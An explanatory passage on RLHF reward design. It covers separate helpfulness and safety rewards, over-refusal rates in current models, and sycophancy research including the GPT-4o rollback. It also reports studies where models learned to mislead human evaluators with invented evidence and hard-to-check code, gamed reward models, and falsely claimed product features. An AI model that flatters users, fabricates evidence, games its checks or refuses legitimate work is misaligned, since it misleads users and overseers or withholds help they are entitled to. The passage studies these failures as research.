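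Model size may explain why these findings differ from the 2022 results. The largest models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and small reward models also performed poorly on mixed data in Anthropic's experiments. A larger network may have room to represent the two aims separately, but nobody has confirmed this by repeating the neuron experiments on a large model. The two studies also used different tests. Bai and colleagues measured accuracy on further comparisons by the same crowdworkers, while Tanwar and Atanasova used outside benchmarks.

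A larger reward model can be better at recognising harmful requests, but people still have to decide how much risk to accept when the same answer would help both a chemist and a poisoner. If raters record only an overall preference, the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on which answers they happened to prefer. Several developers have therefore collected separate ratings for the two qualities, or scored them separately, and combined them using an explicit rule.

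### Separate reward models with a switch

For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than a million comparisons, collected under separate guidelines for each. Raters working on safety wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and chose the safest response. The areas of risk included crime, hatred, and unqualified medical, legal and financial advice. A good response was supposed to deal with any immediate danger first, then explain the risks, and then give further information if possible.

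The safety raters also recorded whether each response was safe. In 35% of the pairs neither response was safe, so the preferred response was still unsafe. In 47% both were safe, and in 18% only the preferred response was safe. Meta left out any pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

In training, a switch decided which of the two scores counted:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
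- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

This rule removes one incentive for over-refusal. When a user asks for a recipe and the response passes the 0.15 safety threshold, a higher safety score doesn't increase the reward, so adding a warning about kitchen knives helps only if it raises the helpfulness score. On a tagged prompt, however, helpfulness has no direct effect, and a constructive answer gets a higher reward than a bare refusal only to the extent that the safety raters preferred it.

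The threshold also misses many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low. An unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could therefore easily receive the full helpfulness score.

Using separate reward models improved accuracy modestly. On comparisons about safety, the safety model matched raters' choices 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On comparisons about helpfulness, the safety model matched them 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%. The differences would probably have been larger if Meta had not trained each model partly on the other's comparisons.

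Meta also tested how safety data affect helpfulness by keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and gradually adding up to 100,000 safety examples. The average safety score rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed level. Because an average can hide rare failures, the researchers also counted refusals. These became more common as safety data increased, but reached only about 0.05% on ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

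### A limit on average harm

A switch uses only one of the two scores at a time. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses both at once and sets a limit on harm. The Peking University researchers had crowdworkers check each response against 14 categories of harm and call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The crowdworkers then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer can rank first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness, so the crowdworkers don't have to decide which matters more.

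Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on overall preference in a different exercise. Researchers who checked a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher numbers. Rankings alone would leave the zero point arbitrary, as they do for any reward model. The safe and unsafe labels fix it, because training also pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and that of safe responses below it. The policy's task is then

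maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where d is a safety margin that the developer chooses. To solve this, Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for optimising under a limit. The policy maximises reward − λ × cost, and the weight λ changes during training. When the average cost is over the limit λ rises, and when it is under the limit λ falls.

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into locked cars. The table gives three possible answers with invented scores. The last three columns show reward − λ × cost.

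| Answer | Reward | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| General overview | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |

With no weight on cost, the instructions score highest, and with a weight of 0.5, the overview does. With a weight of 2, the refusal scores highest because it is rewarded for being far safer than necessary. Anthropic's early policies had a similar problem. Here, though, a policy that always refused would have an average cost well below the limit, so λ would fall until the overview scored highest again.

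The limit applies to the average cost, so safe answers can offset dangerous ones. With d = 0, the best policy in this example gives the overview two-thirds of the time and the working instructions one-third of the time. Its average cost is zero, and its average reward is 2.33 instead of 2. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a limit on every response but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they used the margin d to compensate. With d = 1, the best policy in this example always gives the overview.

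They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three successive rounds, adding new red-team prompts from the second round on. On their test prompts, many of which invited harm, the share of harmful responses fell from 53% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 Elo points more helpful than the original, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons. Alpaca had not been trained on preferences, so it was easy to improve.

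Dai and colleagues tested whether a changing weight works better than a fixed one by trying seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, fixing the weight at the value where λ, the changing weight, settles should lead to the same best policy. Perhaps none of the seven was close enough to that value, or perhaps adjusting the weight during training helps the model get nearer to the optimum.

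The approach depends on the cost model, which correctly classified about 85% of responses as safe or unsafe in the second and third rounds. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the model's reliance on rankings, which force it to give one of two responses a higher cost even when both are harmless. The critics also say it tends to penalise alarming words regardless of context, and cite two safe responses that it marked as unsafe. The safe and unsafe labels should counteract the ranking problem by pushing the costs of both harmless responses below zero, but evidently this does not always work. The critics propose training a cost model to classify responses directly and replacing the changing λ with a fixed penalty.

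### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models to decide from the wording of a request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this could fail. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the exact electrical specifications for igniting a firework composition from a distance, and it supplied them. When they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words, o3 refused outright.

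Their alternative judges the response instead of the request. Two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), and the reward is the product:

r = h × s

A response that seriously violates OpenAI's policy gets s = 0, so it earns no reward however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low h, so it also earns little. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, so a response that declines the request can still do well if it gives a clear reason and suggests something useful the user could do instead. This is close to the "hostage negotiator" behavior that Anthropic had wanted three years earlier.

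For the question about car thieves, working instructions might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would get 0.1, and a general overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would get 0.6. The overview gets the highest reward of the three, as OpenAI intends, since its policy allows broad descriptions of commonly known methods. But multiplying the scores still lets a gain in one offset some loss in the other. An overview with a little too much detail, scoring 0.8 on both, would get 0.64, more than the fully safe overview.

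The safety score follows a written policy for each type of content, an approach related to constitutional AI and rule-based rewards. A response about criminal activity counts as harmful if it would make harm materially easier to carry out, for instance by giving step-by-step guidance or help with troubleshooting. The user's intent also matters when it is clear. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to others.

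Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new training method made responses safer when the user's intention was unclear. Safety was otherwise about the same, except for a small decline on malicious requests about crime. Helpfulness rose slightly on most prompts, and by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious ones.

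The gain on malicious prompts partly reflects how the scale works. A bare refusal scores 1, a response with safety advice scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives scores 3. A model that explains its refusals will therefore score higher, even if the explanation is of no use to someone with bad intentions. The gain was also measured only on responses that the grader had judged safe.

Human reviewers provide a better check, because they did not see OpenAI's policy and applied their own standards. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and also preferred it when asked to weigh safety and helpfulness together.

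OpenAI used the method for GPT-5. On prompts related to biological weapons, GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3. Among the responses that a grader judged unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so safety training may not explain all of the improvement. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work by other researchers, who train models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

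### Over-refusal in current models

Over-refusal of ordinary requests has become rare in the models for which developers publish figures. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a LessWrong commentary, gives Anthropic's figures for harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of them, Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% and Opus 4.5 refused 0.23%. Opus 4.5 also handled 99.78% of harmful requests correctly. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

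These averages are low, but the refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. Opus 4.5's mistaken refusals were mainly on questions about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. A historian or a security engineer could encounter such refusals regularly, although most users never would.

Developers still differ widely in how their models handle biology requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested a range of leading models on the same biological research prompts. Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Amazon Nova Pro refused fewer than 1% of them, while Kimi K2.6 refused about 95%. A high refusal rate is not always a fault, because many of the prompts involved real risk. But three models refused more than half of the prompts that were written to be legitimate research requests.

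Improving either helpfulness or harmlessness can still worsen the other. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of its coding assistant, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Some refusals now come from separate classifiers, which Anthropic runs alongside its most capable models to block dangerous uses. Claude Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity tasks, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for it and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless requests. They make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Changing the reward in RLHF would not remove these refusals, because the trained model does not produce them.

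## Why do raters reward agreement and miss errors?

Raters can approve of a poor response because it agrees with the user, or because they don't notice that it is wrong. Suppose a user writes, "We only use 10% of our brains, so how do I unlock the rest?" A response that offers five exercises for the unused 90% relies on a popular myth. A rater might choose it because it is encouraging, or because the rater believes the myth too.

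Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interest. Researchers don't measure it consistently. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five kinds of measurement and found that current research doesn't test whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. The word suggests a motive to flatter, but most tests only record whether a model's answer moves towards the user's view.

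### How the assistants of 2023 treated mistaken users

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In one test they asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, and sometimes added that the user liked or disliked it. The comments became warmer or harsher to match the user's opinion, although the text was the same.

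In another test, the assistant answered a factual question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants often then replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, even when they had said they were highly confident. Accuracy also fell when the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". It fell by up to 27%, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4.

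In the last test, the user credited each of 15 famous poems to the wrong poet. Every assistant could name the true author when asked directly, but they often analysed the poem as the work of the poet the user had named.

All five models had been trained on human feedback, which made the feedback a possible cause but didn't prove it was one. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at which responses raters had chosen.

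### Do raters prefer agreement?

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each of 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped a response win. Raters apparently liked both, but when the user is wrong, a response can't be truthful and also match the user's beliefs.

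Anthropic's crowdworkers judged answers to messages they had written themselves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suspect that this makes the bias worse. Someone who believes the brain myth and asks about it also judges which answer is better. They conjecture that independent raters would produce less sycophantic reward models, but they haven't tested this.

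Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that independent raters would not solve the whole problem. The researchers showed crowdworkers two responses to each of 266 misconceptions, one that explained the mistake and one that persuasively agreed with it. The crowdworkers had not written the messages and were not allowed to look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

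The reward model used to train Claude 2 behaved similarly. It generally scored the explained correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Against a correction with no explanation, the sycophantic response won 95% of the time. The researchers had picked each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts for its high score, so the experiment shows how well skilful flattery can do but is weaker evidence about ordinary flattery.

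When the researchers inserted a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, the same reward model favoured responses that were less sycophantic. It had evidently learned something about which responses were true, but gave this too little weight by default.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

Training can make a model much more agreeable even if raters only slightly prefer agreement. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results, so a fixed gap in reward has a larger effect as β shrinks.

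Suppose the reference model endorses the brain myth 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and that endorsing it gets 0.5 more reward than correcting it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters then choose endorsement 62% of the time. The odds of endorsement start at 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. With β = 0.25, training to the optimum multiplies these odds by exp(0.5 / 0.25), or 7.39, which raises them to 3.17. The policy then endorses the myth about 76% of the time.

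| β | Odds multiplied by | Rate of endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 7.39 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98% |

A much smaller bias has the same effect if β is also smaller. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a 51-to-49 split in favour of endorsement brings the rate to 76%. These figures describe the optimum that training moves toward, and PPO usually stops short of it.

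The same reasoning covers any behaviour, including ones that raters never think about. Write t for 1/β, so that t grows as the penalty is relaxed, and q for the optimal policy's probability of a response. Since q is proportional to the reference probability times exp(t × r), a small increase in t changes it at the rate

dq/dt = q × (r − average r)

Responses with above-average reward gain probability and the others lose it. Now let g be 1 for a response that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. The average of g is the rate of endorsement. Multiplying both sides by g and adding up over all responses gives

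d(rate)/dt = average of g × (r − average r) = Cov(g, r)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when endorsement and reward tend to go together. If s is the current rate of endorsement, this equals

s × (1 − s) × (average reward of endorsements − average reward of corrections)

Relaxing the penalty makes a behaviour more common for as long as that behaviour correlates with reward among the policy's own responses, even if raters didn't reward the behaviour itself. For example, if endorsements tend to be warmer than corrections and raters like warmth, endorsements will become more common.

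The factor s × (1 − s) is close to zero when the reference model almost never endorses the belief. The same bias and β that raised the endorsement rate from 30% to 76% would raise a starting rate of 1% to only 7%. Firm knowledge before RLHF therefore gives some protection against the raters' bias.

Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this result that compares the policy directly with the reference model. They also warn that under strong optimization, the gap in average scores can be a misleading guide to whether endorsement rises or falls. For example, if every endorsement scores 1, while one correction in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0, corrections average only 0.3. With β = 2, endorsement rises from 30% to 34%, but with β = 0.5 it falls to 7% because the policy concentrates on the corrections that score 3. A few flattering responses with very high scores could instead raise endorsement.

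Shapira and colleagues tested whether agreement earns more reward than accuracy. They used factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the responses that sided with the user had the higher average score.

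They then took a model trained on demonstrations, sampled several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more samples made sycophantic answers more common on questions where agreement scored higher, and less common on the rest. Optimising for these reward models thus improves truthfulness on most questions but reduces it on a large minority.

This helps to explain some mixed results from 2023. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to select responses, the assistant repeated users' mistakes less often, but during Claude 2's reinforcement learning it repeated them more often and its feedback on users' work became more biased. The same reward model's correlation with agreement can vary with the starting model and the prompts.

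*One Bias After Another* (2026) takes questions on which a reward model prefers the right answer, then has the user's message suggest a wrong one. Every reward model tested then preferred the suggested answer more than 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it in April 2025, because the update had made the model markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions.

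The reward for ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combined several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the response. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that users' feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreement.

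Changing the weights in a combined reward can make training encourage a behavior it would otherwise discourage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that endorsing a user's false belief loses 0.3 points on the primary signal and gains 0.5 on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the primary one, endorsement loses 0.05 points overall, and training makes it rarer. If the weights are equal, it gains 0.2 points, and training makes it more common. The people who gave the thumbs ratings had also written the messages, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement increases the bias.

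Before OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o, the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and decided to release the new version. It later called this the wrong decision.

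The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more approval should do well on these measures, whether or not its responses deserve it.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

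OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. A shorter statement from earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which fits the later account but adds no evidence for it. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, and the theory predicts this kind of result, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the change it caused. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before each release and to letting bad behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good.

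### Errors that raters can't see

A rater who dislikes flattery will still approve a wrong answer if the mistake is well hidden. When raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, correctness earns no reward, and they choose whichever answer is more convincing for other reasons. A policy can therefore gain approval by making fewer mistakes or by making them harder to spot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the second route in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In their programming task, another small model wrote code for a difficult problem. They trained the models with PPO, then asked people to judge outputs for 250 questions from each task without telling them which outputs came from the trained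 version. The 35 readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The ten programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The table shows the percentage-point change in how often people judged an output correct, and how often they accepted a wrong one. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

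| Task | Source of the reward | Approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | Reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. If half of the answers are wrong and raters accept 70.2% of the wrong ones instead of 46.7%, approval rises by about 12 points with no gain in accuracy.

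The programmers missed errors even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it. The code had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so they relied on simple tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained one was better at it. One argument about academic publishing cited invented economic statistics, which convinced the evaluator.

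*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the reading experiment's code, which they found while trying to build on it. These problems undermine the experiment as proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, which is how readers have often taken it. During PPO, the software cut each story off so early that in 86–88% of cases the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. Since the policy could not learn the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, training could reward only persuasive argument. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

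They then repeated the training with the full stories and a newer model that could read them, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. They did this for only one of the two reading set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from letting the model and the judge see the full text.

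The original researchers defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique. They say truncation is common in popular training software. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because a person with little time can't check a long document either.

This reply is partly right, since raters do judge reports and programs too long to check. The human results are also still a valid measure of how well these particular models fooled people. But the paper presented the set-up as standard RLHF without mentioning the missing text, and the corrected run suggests that training rewards the truth when the model can learn it and the judge can see it. The programming result is more reliable. The software cut off roughly a third of the problems, which may have contributed to the effect, but the critics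 would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of it. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on actual correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different experiment. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the study's Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

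### Sycophancy from outside RLHF

Human ratings can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because Claude 2 already showed some of it when its reinforcement learning began. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ranging from base models, trained only to predict the next token, to finished assistants. They asked the models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave to every option.

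Putting a sentence like "I think the answer is B" before the question made B more likely in every base model tested. A professor's opinion shifted their answers more than that of a stranger who is usually wrong. This is unsurprising in a network trained to predict human writing, where experts' claims tend to be right. Some of the effect isn't deference, since merely mentioning an option had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement. Later training changed the strength of these influences but mostly kept their ranking.

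When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answer, but every model with further training dropped it more often than its base did. If the user also named another option, these models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had got right. Most switched almost as often when they had strongly favoured their first answer.

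Sycophancy appeared after training on demonstrations, before any preference training. In OLMo 2, every later stage made it worse. In Tülu 3, the version trained only on demonstrations was the most sycophantic, and training on preferences with DPO reduced the problem. Preference training can therefore strengthen or weaken sycophancy, as we would expect from the covariance rule. Yao and colleagues can't tell which part of the training causes the difference.

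Their results also make it harder to tell whether newer models have improved. Post-training increased the lead of a model's preferred answer over the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty. A bigger lead takes more pressure to overturn, so a newer model may change its answer less often while giving the user's opinion just as much weight. The bigger lead also makes it harder for a user to correct the model when it is wrong.

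Some models are better at resisting a user's suggested answer. GPT-4 was the hardest to sway in 2023, and the released version of Qwen2.5 changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers when the user named an alternative, fewer than its base model did. But Yao and colleagues tested small models that answered with a single letter and no reasoning, and the other measurements from 2026 concern reward models. These results don't show how much the large commercial assistants have improved since the GPT-4o episode.

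### Removing the reward for agreement

If agreement with false beliefs earns extra reward, a developer can subtract it. In the brain example, taking 0.5 points from every endorsement lowers the endorsement rate from 76% to the reference model's 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of this form is the smallest change, in terms of KL divergence, that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It doesn't remove sycophancy the model had before this training. It also requires a way to detect both whether a response endorses a belief and whether that belief is false. Shapira and colleagues haven't yet trained a model with the penalty.

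Agreement is hard to penalise without side effects because users are often right, and a model that always contradicted them would be no more accurate than one that always agreed. *One Bias After Another* reports that an attempt to remove the bias from reward models could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other damage.

Another approach is to score agreement separately. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes reward models built from a written rubric, so that a developer can find the item for sycophancy and change its weight. The test measured whether a model's assessment of a text changed when the user claimed to like or dislike it. Adjusting the weight reduced this bias in all three models tested, and the effect carried over to kinds of text that were absent from training. Some bias remained, partly because the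 grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic of two responses the lower sycophancy score. In those cases, even a heavy penalty for sycophancy favours the wrong response.

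## What is lost when each response is rewarded on its own?

A clarifying question contains no answer, so a rater who judges it on its own sees nothing the user can use. The question becomes useful a turn or two later, after training has already assigned the reward. Training also assigns the reward for advice before anyone has acted on it, so the results of bad advice don't lower its reward.

### A guess against a question

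Take the user who has lost enthusiasm for a career, and suppose that half of such users are bored and half are exhausted. A list of new projects to take on suits only the bored ones. The assistant can guess boredom and give the list at once. Or it can ask which it is and then answer, in which case the answer suits 95% of users. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Suppose raters see only the first response. Bored raters choose the list over the question. Among exhausted raters, 60% choose the question and 40% choose the list because they see it as at least an attempt to help. With equal numbers of bored and exhausted raters, the list wins 70% of comparisons.

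| | List at once | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won when raters see one response | 70% | 30% |
| Users who end up with a suitable answer | 50% | 95% |
| Value, minus 0.1 for the trouble of replying | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70-to-30 split in favor of guessing corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 points. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of guessing by about 4,800. A model that originally asked its question nine times in ten would then ask it about once in 530 conversations.

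If raters instead score whole conversations by how useful they were, as in the last row, asking the question scores much higher than guessing. But with 0.1 deducted for the extra turn, asking is worthwhile only when a guess would suit fewer than 85% of users.

Showing raters whole conversations isn't enough if they still only pick the better one, because their choice doesn't show how much it matters to them. A bored user will pick the list, since both conversations end well and the list is quicker. Nearly all the exhausted users will pick the question. The list then wins slightly more than half of the comparisons, although the exhausted users have far more at stake, as the poor students did in the Pell Grant example.

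The example also slightly overstates the harm of guessing. An exhausted user can reply "I'm not bored, I'm worn out" and get a better list, so a wrong guess may waste only the time spent reading it. Asking first matters more when the wrong answer is long, or when the user acts on it without noticing that it doesn't fit.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that one-turn ratings lead assistants to so often assume a single reading of an ambiguous request. This fits the mild preference for direct advice among Anthropic's crowdworkers, though Zhang and colleagues don't test the explanation on human raters. They test a remedy on factual questions to which different people had given different answers. For each answer, they simulate a user who wants it, let that user reply to the model's clarifying question, and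 check whether the model then gives that answer. They rank responses by the share of simulated users satisfied, which avoids the problem with picking winners. They break ties in favor of the direct answer so that the model doesn't ask needlessly.

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 4–5% better after this training than after training on one-turn preferences, on a measure of how well their answers matched the ones users wanted. They also became somewhat better at judging when to ask.

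### Scoring a response by the conversation it leads to

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, apply the idea to longer tasks. They score a response by simulating what follows it:

score = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

A language model plays a user with a goal hidden from the assistant, such as a particular article the user wants written. Task success is measured by comparing the final product with that goal. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, and another language model rates engagement. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so the simulation runs only a few turns ahead. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

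In one of the paper's cases, which resembles the career example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One response gives code immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, neither of which the user asked for. The other response asks about these choices first. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the first response. The score based on simulated turns strongly favoured the second, which led to code that passed every test.

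The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model only told to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the best-known version of the trained model raised the share of coding problems solved from 11.0% to 13.0% and of hard maths problems from 12.5% to 16.5%, and its conversations were shorter. These are modest gains from a low base. Engagement rose much more, but training had rewarded it directly.

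The test with people is more persuasive. Wu and colleagues had 201 crowdworkers each write a document with an assistant over at least eight turns. Those who used the new model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original. One user of the original complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

The training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, the new model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16.3% for the original. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%, and some crowdworkers complained of having to repeat themselves.

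Later work is mostly about how to divide credit among the turns of a conversation. According to *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), a single reward at the end slows learning and can teach a model spurious solutions, so its method derives a reward for each turn from the final outcome. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off in when to measure a response's effect. Measuring the user's state one turn later shows clearly which response changed it but can miss delayed effects, while measuring over a long horizon catches those effects but mixes in the influence of later responses. To address this, the method simulates a limited number of turns, as CollabLLM does.

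These methods rely on simulated users partly because human judgements of whole conversations are expensive. *MUSIC* (2025) notes that most pairs in the common preference datasets cover a single turn or differ only in the last turn.

Training on longer conversations doesn't fix a faulty reward model either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the policy continued its own conversations and received the average of the reward model's scores for its replies. It still exploited some of the same weaknesses as in one-turn training, for example by asking many questions. A policy can thus earn reward for questions that make it look attentive, whether or not the answers would help.

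### Letting raters see what happened

Raters can see the value of a clarifying question within a few turns, but the results of advice may appear only after the conversation ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating is a forecast of those results, and that the assistant's words influence the forecast. Training on such ratings therefore rewards responses that make users too optimistic. They propose simulating what happens next and showing it to raters before they judge the response.

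The simulation may be inaccurate, but its errors don't depend on how the assistant described things. An assistant that oversells a television raises the buyer's hopes but doesn't improve the simulated television.

Their main test simulates a shop. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the list of features. The customer asks about the options, then buys one or none. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the item is unsuitable, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. Language models played the customers and raters during training. When the raters gave their ratings before the outcome, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked.

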